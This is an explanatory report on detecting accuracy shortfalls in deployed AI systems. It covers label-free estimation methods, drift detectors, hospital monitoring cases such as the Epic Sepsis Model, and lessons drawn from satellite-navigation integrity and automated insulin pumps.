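Suppose the second model disagrees with the X-ray system on 8% of 1,500 unlabelled images. If the second model were always right, the system's estimated error rate would be 8%. On 100 images labelled by radiologists, the two disagree on 7%, but the system is wrong on 11%. The disagreement rate therefore understates the error rate by about 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8 + (11 − 7) = 12%.

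If the second model is poor, the estimate is less precise but still right on average. The method can learn from past data how much weight to give that model's guesses.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one test they gradually added noise to photographs, and in the other they gave a language model harder questions:

| | Error passed the limit | Alert with labels alone | Alert with labels and guesses |
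|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

The guesses cut the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, which is useful but small relative to the number of extra cases. A better second model, GPT-4.1, helped more in the second test, where its guesses brought the alert at about step 450. A method that used no true labels never raised an alert on the photographs during the experiment.

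These delays would be longer under a stricter limit on false alerts. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alert, which many hospitals would find too high.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

When no labels are available, the system's own confidence is the most obvious substitute. If average confidence drops from 95% to 88%, accuracy may have dropped too. But drift often makes a system overconfident, and average confidence then falls less than accuracy does.

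Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple improvement called *average thresholded confidence*. Using labelled cases from the original test, the provider sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the system's error rate. If the system got 5% of the cases wrong, 5% should fall below the threshold. Later, the provider measures the share of new cases that fall below that threshold. If 12% do, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

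The provider can also estimate the error rate by training two models on the same data with different random starting points and measuring the share of cases on which they disagree. This doubles the computation needed for training, and the estimate misses mistakes that both models make.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many kinds of new data. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy:

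| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images from new sources | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images of land use | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the best of the three throughout. An average gap of 1 or 2 points could support a useful warning, but it is hardly small enough for a 98% floor, where a gap of 2 points would double the error rate. In the last row, true accuracy could easily be near 70% when the estimate is 90%. Unfortunately, new kinds of cases are a common reason to worry about accuracy. The promotion system receives them when the company merges with another firm.

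The *suitability filter* turns such signals into a decision about whether accuracy has fallen. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) combined twelve signals from a classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two best answers. They trained a small model to predict from these signals whether each answer was right. The filter then compares the average prediction for new cases with the average for the original test cases.

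The filter starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than the permitted margin, and returns "suitable" only if the evidence against that is strong. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". The sequential tests above, by contrast, raise an alert only when the evidence of a fall is strong. A provider that adopts the broad meaning of an accuracy shortfall, which includes a lack of proof that accuracy is sufficient, needs a test closer to the filter.

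Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on the satellite images, with no permitted margin. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy on the new images was more than 3 points lower than in the original test. It occasionally made mistakes when the fall was smaller. It was also often inconclusive when accuracy was equal or up to 3 points higher, so a trigger based on it would sometimes alert people when the system was working well.

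The filter's statistical guarantee holds only if its predictions are well calibrated on the new data, and checking calibration requires labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time and adjusting the margin. For example, if the filter overestimates accuracy on the new data by 5 points and the permitted fall is 3 points, the estimated accuracy must be at least 2 points higher than in the original test.

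*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) applies the same idea to continuous monitoring, using a second model to estimate the errors and a test that controls false alerts. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free methods of this kind rely on calibration assumptions that are hard to validate.

### Why no label-free method always works

That objection applies to every method in this group. Suppose 10% of the complaints that reach the police contain a certain phrase, which has always meant that the complaint is false. The complaint-sorting system has learned this and is right 95% of the time overall. Then real victims start using the phrase, and every complaint that contains it is now true. Accuracy falls to 85%, but the texts, the system's answers and its confidence all look the same as before.

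A label-free method uses only the texts and the system's output. These are the same before and after the change, so the method must give the same estimate both times, even though accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%. An estimate of 95% would be 10 points too high after the change, and an estimate of 90% would be 5 points wrong both times. A better label-free method would not help, because the data don't contain the information it would need.

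Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about a classifier, one can work out its accuracy on new data from unlabelled cases only if those cases, the old data and the assumptions about the change together determine how the new inputs relate to the right answers. Anyone who knew that relationship could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original problem.

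Even two reasonable assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose an X-ray system diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow. In the original data, 20% of patients had a shadow, half of those had pneumonia, and nobody without a shadow did. The system was therefore right 90% of the time. Now 40% of patients have a shadow.

- If a shadow still means pneumonia half the time, the system is wrong about 20% of patients, and accuracy has fallen to 80%. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*.
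- If pneumonia has simply become more common, and causes a shadow as often as it did before, most of the new shadows are real pneumonia. Accuracy has risen to 92.5%. This is *label shift*.

The unlabelled X-rays are identical in the two cases. A doctor who knows of a pneumonia outbreak might reasonably choose the second assumption, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. The suitability filter covers only covariate shift.

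Labels from a few dozen patients with a shadow would show which assumption is correct, since about half of them would have pneumonia under the first and about 81% under the second. Even a small, steady supply of labels is therefore valuable, and a provider should be wary of replacing the control sample with a label-free estimate.

### When drift and accuracy come apart

Many monitoring tools test whether the inputs have changed, without estimating accuracy. People then have to work out whether the change matters. In one of AESIA's examples, the ethnic mix of the employees in the promotion system's data moves far from its historical average, and the monitoring system emails the responsible team. The alert is useful because the team then investigates and finds that the promotion system disadvantages some employees.

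The arrival of Covid-19 was a natural test of such tools. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a classifier for 14 conditions. A drift detector that used both the images and the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, although the classifier's average area under the ROC curve barely changed.

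The drift may have been harmless and the alert false, but Kore and colleagues argue that performance figures alone are an unreliable way to find drift, and that hospitals should monitor the inputs too. Their other results partly support this. When they artificially changed the mix of patients, averages over all conditions moved by less than 3%, while figures for individual conditions were more likely to reveal a change. The area under the curve also measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, so it can stay constant while the classifier makes more mistakes at the fixed threshold doctors use.

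The detector found a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. It also needed many images. It detected a 40% increase in the share of men with samples of 4,000, but none of the increases they tried with samples of 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

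Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created a case in which drift was certain to be harmless. They altered the internal representations (the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer) of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final step ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the internal representations raised an alarm for all six alterations, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

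They then changed the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and lower contrast. The internal monitor raised alarms in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. Alarms that frequent do little to show which changes cause harm. The average shift in the output probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened, but the internal representations were better for some other kinds of harm. Neither classifier had reached the minimum quality set for the study, so the results are better evidence about what the monitors respond to than about patient safety.

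People also cannot reliably judge how much a change in the data will harm a model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tracked the errors of a network trained on undistorted ones. Shifting the digits sideways looked like the mildest distortion, but it was the only one that consistently caused a serious rise in errors.

It is therefore best to treat a drift alert as a reason to collect labels, as Kore and colleagues recommend when labels are expensive. After a merger, the company using the promotion system would assess a few hundred of the new employees by hand and decide from the results whether to keep using the system for them. But a provider that collects labels only after a drift alert will miss a fall in accuracy that occurs without visible drift, as in the police example, so it should also keep a small random control sample running all the time.

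### How hospitals have found problems

In the best-known case, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported too many alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They reported this three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked how the number of alerts had changed in Michigan and three other health systems:

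| Weeks after first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

A chart of the share of patients with an alert would probably have shown the change by the second week, before the hospital acted. Such a chart needs no labels and takes almost no effort to make. The raw number of alerts would have shown the change later, because the number of patients was falling at the same time.

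Neither figure proves that the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may really have needed attention. Pausing the alerts was still defensible because nobody had tested the model on Covid-19 patients and the nurses could not keep up with the alerts.

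The model may also have been weak from the beginning. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, in an independent validation, the model identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A chart that compares a system with its own past cannot detect this kind of failure, because the system's accuracy has not changed. The hospital has to measure accuracy on its own patients and compare it with a fixed minimum.

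Slow declines are harder for staff to notice than a flood of alerts. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a different sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients in intensive care, the model missed about one more case of sepsis and raised about seven more false alarms than it had with the earlier patients. A CUSUM chart could detect this change, which a nurse who sees a few of these patients each week is unlikely to notice.

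*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails technical staff about failures every day, the team reviews control charts every week, and each algorithm has a yearly review.

The automatic checks mostly found problems with the flow of images. Two algorithms dropped to zero runs a week. One had stopped receiving scans because technicians had changed the description of that type of scan. For the other, a change to the hospital's computer systems had stopped images from reaching it. A third chart showed a sudden peak in use, which the team traced to a new user who was approving results by mistake.

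None of these checks measures whether an output is right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) warns that a system can stay available and return valid responses while its predictions get worse. At the Mayo Clinic, the team learns of wrong outputs mainly when staff report them. For three algorithms that outline organs or other structures, though, specialists correct the outlines as part of their normal work, and the team keeps the corrected versions, which serve as labels at no extra cost. Other providers could look for similar corrections in their users' routine work before paying for a separate control sample.

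Most hospitals probably do less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. The other 42% presumably depend on staff to notice and report problems, as the nurses in Michigan did.

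## How do satellite navigation and insulin pumps warn users that accuracy is not assured?

Engineers have built warnings into satellite navigation because a pilot descending through cloud has only seconds to notice a problem, whereas hospitals that rely on staff to notice a failing AI system may need weeks. Automated insulin pumps also warn users when readings become unreliable, but they leave much more of the checking to the user.

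### A limit on an error that nobody can see

A GPS receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. These measurements contain errors, for example because a satellite's clock is slightly wrong or because the upper atmosphere delays the signal. A pilot cannot see the resulting position error without knowing the aircraft's true position.

A *satellite-based augmentation system* estimates how large the positioning error could be. It has ground stations at precisely surveyed locations, so it can compare the position the satellites indicate with the true one. A master station turns these comparisons into corrections and error limits, which other satellites relay to aircraft. Examples are WAAS in the United States, which has 38 ground stations, and EGNOS in Europe.

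The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines *integrity* as the trust that users can place in a system's information, including its ability to warn them in time when they must not use it. GPS World cautions that aviation's meaning of the word differs from the one most users would assume. Four other terms make it measurable:

| Term | Meaning | Closest equivalent for an AI system |
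|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest error an operation can tolerate without a warning | The accuracy floor |
| Protection level | A distance that the error almost certainly does not exceed | The lower confidence bound on accuracy |
| Time to alert | The longest permitted delay before the warning | A maximum detection delay |
| Integrity risk | The probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning | The probability of a missed shortfall |

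A protection level in satellite navigation is only loosely equivalent to a lower confidence bound on an AI system's accuracy, because the protection level applies to one position at one moment, while the confidence bound applies to a rate over many cases.

The alert limit depends on what the aircraft is doing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets these requirements:

| Phase of flight | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Time to alert |
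|---|---|---|---|
| Over the ocean | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes |
| Near the airport | 1.85 km | None | 15 seconds |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 seconds |

### Working out the protection level

An aircraft can use satellite guidance down to 200 feet (about 60 metres), where the pilot must either see the runway or abort the landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *WAAS PAN Report 95* lists this service as available only while the vertical protection level is below 35 m and the horizontal protection level is below 40 m.

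The receiver starts with the uncertainty in its distance to each satellite. It adds the variances (squared standard deviations) of four kinds of error:

σ² = σ²(satellite) + σ²(upper atmosphere) + σ²(lower atmosphere) + σ²(receiver)

If the four standard deviations are 2, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 m, the total is about 3.7 m. The receiver then combines all the satellites, taking account of where they are in the sky, to get a standard deviation for the aircraft's height. It multiplies this by 5.33:

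| Standard deviation of height | Vertical protection level | Result with a 35 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 26.7 m | No alert |
| 7 m | 37.3 m | Alert |

The service becomes unavailable when the standard deviation reaches about 6.6 m. That could happen because the upper atmosphere is disturbed or the receiver has lost a satellite.

*Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* explains why the multiplier is 5.33. If errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 10 million is larger than 5.33 standard deviations. ICAO permits an integrity risk of two in 10 million per approach, but the multiplier is based on a stricter limit of one in 10 million, nearly all of it allocated to vertical errors. At the 95% confidence common in tests of AI systems, the multiplier would be 1.96. A standard deviation of 7 m would then give a protection level of only 13.7 m, which would not trigger an alert,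 but about one error in 20 would exceed that level.

The standard deviations are deliberately too large because real errors do not exactly follow a normal distribution. WAAS normally keeps vertical errors below 1.2 m 95% of the time. When the FAA published the system's performance standard, nobody had observed a vertical error above 12 m in service, according to Inside GNSS's *FAA Publishes WAAS Performance Standard, LPV Approach Procedures*. So a pilot who gets an alert because the protection level is 37 m is probably within a few metres of the indicated height.

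With an alert limit of 35 m, four situations are possible:

| True vertical error | Protection level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 27 m | The pilot gets good guidance |
| 4 m | 37 m | The pilot gets an alert although the position is good |
| 30 m | 27 m | The protection level is wrong, but the error is tolerable |
| 40 m | 27 m | The pilot gets dangerous guidance without an alert |

The alert in the second row occurs because the system can no longer show that the error is within the limit, even if no one has observed an error. This is the same principle as counting a loss of evidence as an accuracy shortfall, and aviation accepts the unnecessary alerts that result. The integrity risk limits how likely the last situation is to occur without a timely warning.

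### Six seconds, and what happens when messages stop

The time to alert runs from when the true error exceeds the protection level until the cockpit equipment gives the warning. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* explains that EGNOS allots 5.2 of its six seconds to the system and 0.8 to the user's display. Few descriptions of AI monitoring set a time limit for each step, although a slow email can delay the warning even when the test is fast.

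The corrections and error limits also expire. On a precise approach, the receiver must stop using any message older than two update periods. Some messages come every six seconds, so the pilot loses the service soon after they stop. AESIA recommends periodic messages to confirm that a system is working, but a person has to notice when one is missing, whereas the aircraft's receiver detects this automatically.

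The ground system marks a satellite "do not use" if it may be faulty, and "not monitored" if the stations cannot observe it well enough to judge. An aircraft may not use a satellite with either mark to compute its corrected position.

WAAS also raises its error limits when evidence is lacking. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* describes measurements of the upper atmosphere on two successive days. On the first day, the signal delay was equivalent to about 8 m almost everywhere, but on the second it ranged from nearly zero to more than 20 m over short distances. When measurements stop fitting the usual model, WAAS raises the limits and keeps them high for some time after conditions seem normal again. It also raises them where measurements are sparse, in case they miss a disturbance. Over North America, disturbances of this kind reduce the availability of vertical guidance by less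 than 0.5%.

### Why a receiver needs a spare satellite

A receiver can also check the satellites against one another without help from the ground, a technique called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM. This matters because GPS operators can take up to two hours to detect and correct a satellite's faulty signal, according to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*.

A receiver needs four satellites to work out its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Four distances normally give a single answer even if one of them is wrong, so the receiver cannot detect the mistake. With a fifth satellite, it can check whether all five distances fit one position. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes this use of redundancy.

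A satellite navigation receiver can detect a fault with five satellites, but needs six to identify the faulty satellite, exclude it and still have a checked position. Similarly, if one person measures the length of a field as 100 m, nobody can tell whether that is right. If a second person measures 160 m, at least one of them is wrong, but it is unclear which. If a third measures 101 m, the second person probably made the mistake.

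With 24 satellites in the constellation, at least five are always visible, so a receiver may be able to detect a fault but not exclude it. A barometric altimeter, which measures height from air pressure, can replace one satellite in the check. The FAA tells pilots to enter the current altimeter setting for this purpose, not the GPS height, because the large errors in GPS height would invalidate the check.

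RAIM generally gives one of two messages:

- **Not enough satellites:** the position may be right, but the receiver cannot check it.
- **Potential error:** the satellites disagree by more than the phase of flight allows.

These messages correspond closely to the two kinds of accuracy shortfall, a loss of evidence and a measured failure. Separate messages are useful because a pilot who sees the one for a measured failure knows that something has probably gone wrong.

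Pilots may still be able to navigate when RAIM is unavailable, but the FAA requires those flying by instruments to actively monitor another means of navigation. Because satellites follow known orbits, software can predict some losses before take-off, so the pilot can use other equipment, change the route, or delay or cancel the flight. Many small receivers for pilots flying by sight have no RAIM and can show a wrong position without warning.

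The method works less well when several satellites share the same fault, because their wrong distances may agree. GPS has never broadcast faulty clock and orbit data from several satellites at once, but its Russian counterpart, GLONASS, has. Basic RAIM also does not replace augmentation on the most precise approaches. A planned successor would support approaches down to 200 feet. It would have to ensure a warning within six seconds, according to ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report*.

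### How an insulin pump leaves automatic mode

*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that Medtronic's MiniMed 670G became the first automated insulin system on the market in 2017. A sensor estimates the wearer's glucose level, and the pump adjusts its steady supply of insulin every five minutes. The system is a "hybrid" because the wearer must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

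AESIA's fictional pump raises an alert over an unusual number of predictions. The 670G depends more directly on accurate glucose readings, which the wearer checks by pricking a finger and testing a drop of blood with a meter. *Current Diabetes Technology* reports that users had to do this every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them.

The pump uses the fingerstick result as a label to check and adjust its sensor. Unlike a promotion system's labels, the result is available almost at once. But the fingerstick is slightly painful, and the user has to do it at work, at school or in the middle of the night.

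If the pump cannot get reliable sensor readings, it leaves automatic mode and returns to delivering insulin at preset rates, so the user has to manage more of the treatment. This *automatic-mode exit* resembles the loss of satellite guidance in that it can happen without proof that a dose was wrong. Users can also end automatic mode themselves, and the system can end it for other reasons, so the number of exits is only a rough guide to how often the sensor was unreliable.

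*10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, a small study of children and adolescents using an early hybrid system, reported 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 in the third month. Fingerstick calibrations fell from 4.3 to 3.4 a day. Even at the lower rates, a user would have about 220 exits and 1,240 calibrations a year.

### How many users gave up

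Many early users stopped using the automation:

| Users of early hybrid systems | Period | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 12 months | 33% |
| Children and young adults | 6 months | 30% |
| Young people, in a separate report | 12 months | 49% |
| Children and adolescents with a structured start | 12 months | None |

The first figure comes from *Closed-loop systems*, a review. The second comes from a study by the nurse and researcher Cari Berget, reported in Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020). The third comes from a conference abstract by Berget, which may cover some of the same patients as her study.

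Others kept the system but used it less. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022), the time 71 children spent in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months.

These users were giving up a treatment that probably worked. In the trial that led to the 670G's approval, adults spent about 1.2 more hours a day with their glucose in the target range than before, and adolescents about 1.7. The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking part in it.

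*Closed-loop systems* lists sensor error alerts, calibrations, fingerstick tests and excess alarms among the main reasons people stop using the systems. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* also mentions problems with insurance and supplies, discomfort from wearing the device, disappointment with the results and other stress in users' lives. None of these studies shows how many people would have continued if the pump had required less of them.

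The last row of the table shows that users do not always give up. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, nobody dropped out, and users still spent 85.6% of their time in automatic mode after a year. The clinic had selected the patients and had them use the sensor alone for the first seven days. The study could not separate the effect of the training from that of the selection, so another clinic that copied only the training might not get the same result.

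### What newer pumps changed

*New closed-loop insulin systems* describes FLAIR, a trial that compared Medtronic's 670G with its successor, the 780G, in adolescents and young adults. The 780G produced fewer alerts and kept users' glucose in the target range for longer. Users spent a similar amount of time with low glucose on both systems. A manufacturer can always reduce alerts by tolerating worse readings, but if Medtronic had only done that, users would probably have had worse results.

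Data from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found that 4,120 users of the 780G spent 94.1% of their time in automatic mode, with 0.9 exits a week. The system itself caused only 0.4 of those weekly exits.

Although the same users had fewer exits, they still did 3.4 fingerstick tests a day, about as many as the daily calibrations the children in the earlier study did in their third month. With a later sensor, 780G users did only about one test a day.

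The difference between old and new pumps may be smaller than these figures suggest. The 4,120 users differed as a group from the children who used the early systems, and people who give up a pump stop contributing data. But *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* also reports that users of several newer systems from different makers spent a median of more than 80% of the time in automatic mode. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a study of a newer tubeless pump, 4 of 80 young people gave up the pump within six months, mainly because they had difficulty accepting the device.

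### What AI systems can borrow

An AI provider can copy several features of satellite navigation without knowing any physics. For example, it can set a separate minimum accuracy for each use, as ICAO does for each phase of flight.

The provider can also make evidence expire. A promotion system's guarantee might lapse 12 months after the last control sample, or when the company merges with another. The software would then notify the company even if everyone had forgotten about the test.

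Another useful idea is to check a complicated component with a simple one. WAAS uses a complex program to estimate satellites' orbits and clocks. The program has an excellent record, but engineers have not analysed every way it could fail, so they treat it as untrusted and use a much simpler monitor to set the error limits. The same caution makes sense for a neural network, which is also too complex to analyse for every possible failure. But the WAAS monitor can check the program against good measurements. A simple monitor without labels can check whether a complaint is in an unfamiliar language, but not whether the complaint is true.

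Engineers know exactly where each ground station is, so the stations provide an almost constant supply of labels. An AI provider could imitate them by running 100 old X-rays with known diagnoses through its system every morning. This would reveal a damaged file or a faulty software update, but it would miss a change in the patients, because the test images would stay the same. Ground stations, by contrast, receive current signals from the same satellites as nearby aircraft, through much the same atmosphere. The closest equivalent for an AI system is to have people label a random sample of current cases, which costs far more than reusing old X-rays.

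The very low integrity risk is harder to copy. To show with 95% confidence that an AI system fails at most once in 10 million cases, a provider would need about 30 million cases without a failure, whereas an accuracy floor of 98% would require only 149. Besides testing, navigation engineers list the possible faults, such as a clock that jumps or a distorted signal, work out how large and how likely each one is, and show that the system protects against it. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a neural network can misread a complaint, and the network's mistakes don't follow a normal distribution.

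Ground stations would make the test easier. An approach counts as 150 seconds, so 38 stations running all year would observe about 8 million periods of that length and reach 30 million in under four years. The periods are not independent, because the stations often observe the same satellites, but few AI systems get labels automatically on anything like this scale.

Redundancy is also weaker in most AI systems. A fault in one satellite usually leaves the others unaffected, so the faulty one stands out, but two neural networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in 5% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25%. If they learned the same misleading patterns, both might be wrong in 4%, and comparing them would miss most errors. To get a check like the one a fifth satellite provides, a provider needs a different source of information,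 such as a blood test to check a diagnosis from an X-ray, or radar to check a car's camera.

Where no such source exists, people have to supply the second measurement, as 670G users did by pricking their fingers to test their blood glucose. A provider that plans to ask radiologists or human resources staff for labels should measure how much work this takes and how many of them still do it after six months. If they stop, the system loses its evidence of accuracy. Under the broad meaning of an accuracy shortfall, it should then send another alert to the same people who grew tired of labeling.

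## How is a trigger's reliability measured and tested?

Aviation authorities limit how often a navigation system may fail to warn a pilot in time. A provider can set similar limits for an accuracy trigger, which can fail in three ways:

- It can raise a *false alert* when there is no shortfall.
- It can miss a shortfall completely.
- It can alert someone too late to prevent harm.

A trigger's reliability can be measured by the share of checks with no shortfall that raise an alert, the share of shortfalls that never raise one, and the detection delay. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which deals with faulty sensors, also counts an alarm as false if it comes before the fault begins, even if the sensor fails later. Without that rule, a trigger that alerted people constantly would score very well, because it would catch every shortfall with no delay.

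The tester also has to decide what counts as a shortfall. An alert may fire because a company has too few labels to show that accuracy meets the minimum, even though accuracy later turns out to have been high enough. That alert was false if a shortfall means only that accuracy was below the minimum, but correct if it also covers accuracy that couldn't be confirmed. The company should therefore count alerts about missing evidence separately from alerts about measured drops below the minimum.

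### What a stricter threshold costs

A provider can reduce false alerts by demanding more evidence, but the alerts then come later. Take the hospital that checks 20 X-rays a day and uses a CUSUM chart to look for a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. Raising or lowering the chart's alert limit of 6.9 would have roughly these effects:

| Alert limit | Time to detect the fall | Average wait for a false alert |
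|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 11 days | 1 year |
| 6.9 | 17 days | 11 years |
| 9.2 | 22 days | 110 years |

Each step up in the limit delays the alert by five or six days and makes false alerts about ten times rarer. The delay matters when accuracy drops only briefly. If a faulty scanner lowers accuracy to 90% for two weeks, a chart with a limit of 4.6 will usually alert someone before the repair, but one with a limit of 9.2 usually won't.

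A low number of false alerts means little if the trigger also misses real changes. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five drift detectors on census data over 30 simulated days. One detector, MMD, almost never raised an alert when nothing had changed, but it also hardly ever raised one when Singh added up to 20 years to people's ages.

Another detector, the population stability index, raised a false alert on every day of a 30-day period without drift when each day's batch contained 50 people. With 250 people a day, it averaged less than one false alert in 30 days. The index sorts people into ten groups and compares each group's share of the batch with its share of the original data. A batch of 50 puts only about five people in each group, so chance alone can change the shares a lot. A provider therefore has to test a trigger at the volume of cases it will handle in use.

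The false-alert rate can also change after testing. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail at its task. The monitor's false-alert rate was 8% to 9% in most simulations, close to its 10% target, but 19% to 37% under compound drift, when failures were frequent.

### Why most alerts can be false

If shortfalls are rare, even a good trigger can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a hospital group checks 20 AI systems every week, or about 1,000 checks a year, and 2% of the checks happen during a real shortfall. The trigger catches 90% of those and has a false-alert rate of 5%.

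| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shortfall | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No shortfall | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, about 27%, are real. A trigger sensitive enough to catch all 20 shortfalls would raise that share only to 29%. Cutting the false-alert rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on how much staff time the false alerts take and how much harm a failing system could do. If staff need two hours to look into each alert, the false ones take up 98 hours a year across all 20 systems. That time is well spent if it finds a system that misses cancers, but may not be worth it for one that sorts the hospital's post. This estimate leaves out any effect of false alerts on how seriously staff take later ones.

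The group could instead alert people only when a second check agrees with the first. If each check has the same error rates and they make mistakes independently, the second check changes the yearly figures as follows:

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 18 | 16 |
| False alerts | 49 | 2 to 3 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 27% | 87% |

Requiring a second check leads to about two more missed shortfalls and a longer delay. If that check is the next weekly one, the average wait during a lasting shortfall roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3 weeks. The group can avoid most of that delay by having radiologists label an extra batch of images on the same day.

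Much of the benefit disappears if the two checks share a weakness, such as relying on the same wrongly labelled images. If half of the false alerts passed the second check, only about 40% of the confirmed alerts would be real. Where harm comes quickly, as with an insulin pump, even a short wait for confirmation may be too long. The pump could take a cautious step at the first alert, then use the second check to decide whether to continue.

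### Can the reviewers keep up?

For case-level triggers, the deployer also has to compare the number of referrals with the time people have to review them:

reviewer hours per day = cases per day × (1 − coverage) × minutes per case ÷ 60

Suppose the police system receives 2,000 complaints a day and has a coverage of 85%, so it refers the other 300 to officers. If an officer needs six minutes for each referral, the referrals take 30 hours a day, and the police need five officers who each spend six hours a day on them.

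If drift reduces coverage to 75%, the system will refer 500 complaints a day. The five officers can handle only 300, so after five days 1,000 complaints will be waiting, which is more than three days' work. Such a backlog is most likely when accuracy has also fallen, because unfamiliar complaints often lower the system's confidence.

A system-level alert can create far more work. If the police respond by taking the system out of use, all 2,000 complaints go to officers, who would need 200 hours a day, or 34 officers, to handle them. A deployer that has staff only for the normal number of referrals can't act on such an alert without letting the complaints wait.

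The police could keep the workload constant by referring only the 300 least certain complaints each day. This would prevent a backlog, but the confidence threshold would change with each day's complaints, so any guarantee about the error rate above a fixed threshold would no longer apply. A fixed threshold is better where errors do serious harm, but the deployer must then find extra reviewers or accept delays when referrals rise.

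### Faults in the trigger itself

A trigger that does well in testing can still fail because of how an organisation builds or runs it. For example, it may share data or a model with the system it checks. If a damaged data feed supplies both the trigger and the system, the trigger may compare wrong answers with equally wrong labels and detect nothing unusual.

A trigger that keeps learning from the system's results can also start to treat failures as normal. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* normally updates its alert threshold only after successful attempts. In one set of tests, updating it after every attempt cut the share of failures it flagged from 94% to 29%. The false-alert rate also fell, from 8.2% to 0.5%, so a provider that checked only false alerts would have thought the change was an improvement.

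To keep the trigger and its test independent of the system, data should reach the trigger by a separate route where possible, and labels should come from people who have not seen the system's answers, as in a well-run control sample.

Triggers can also stop working without anyone noticing. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). One had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and staff found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

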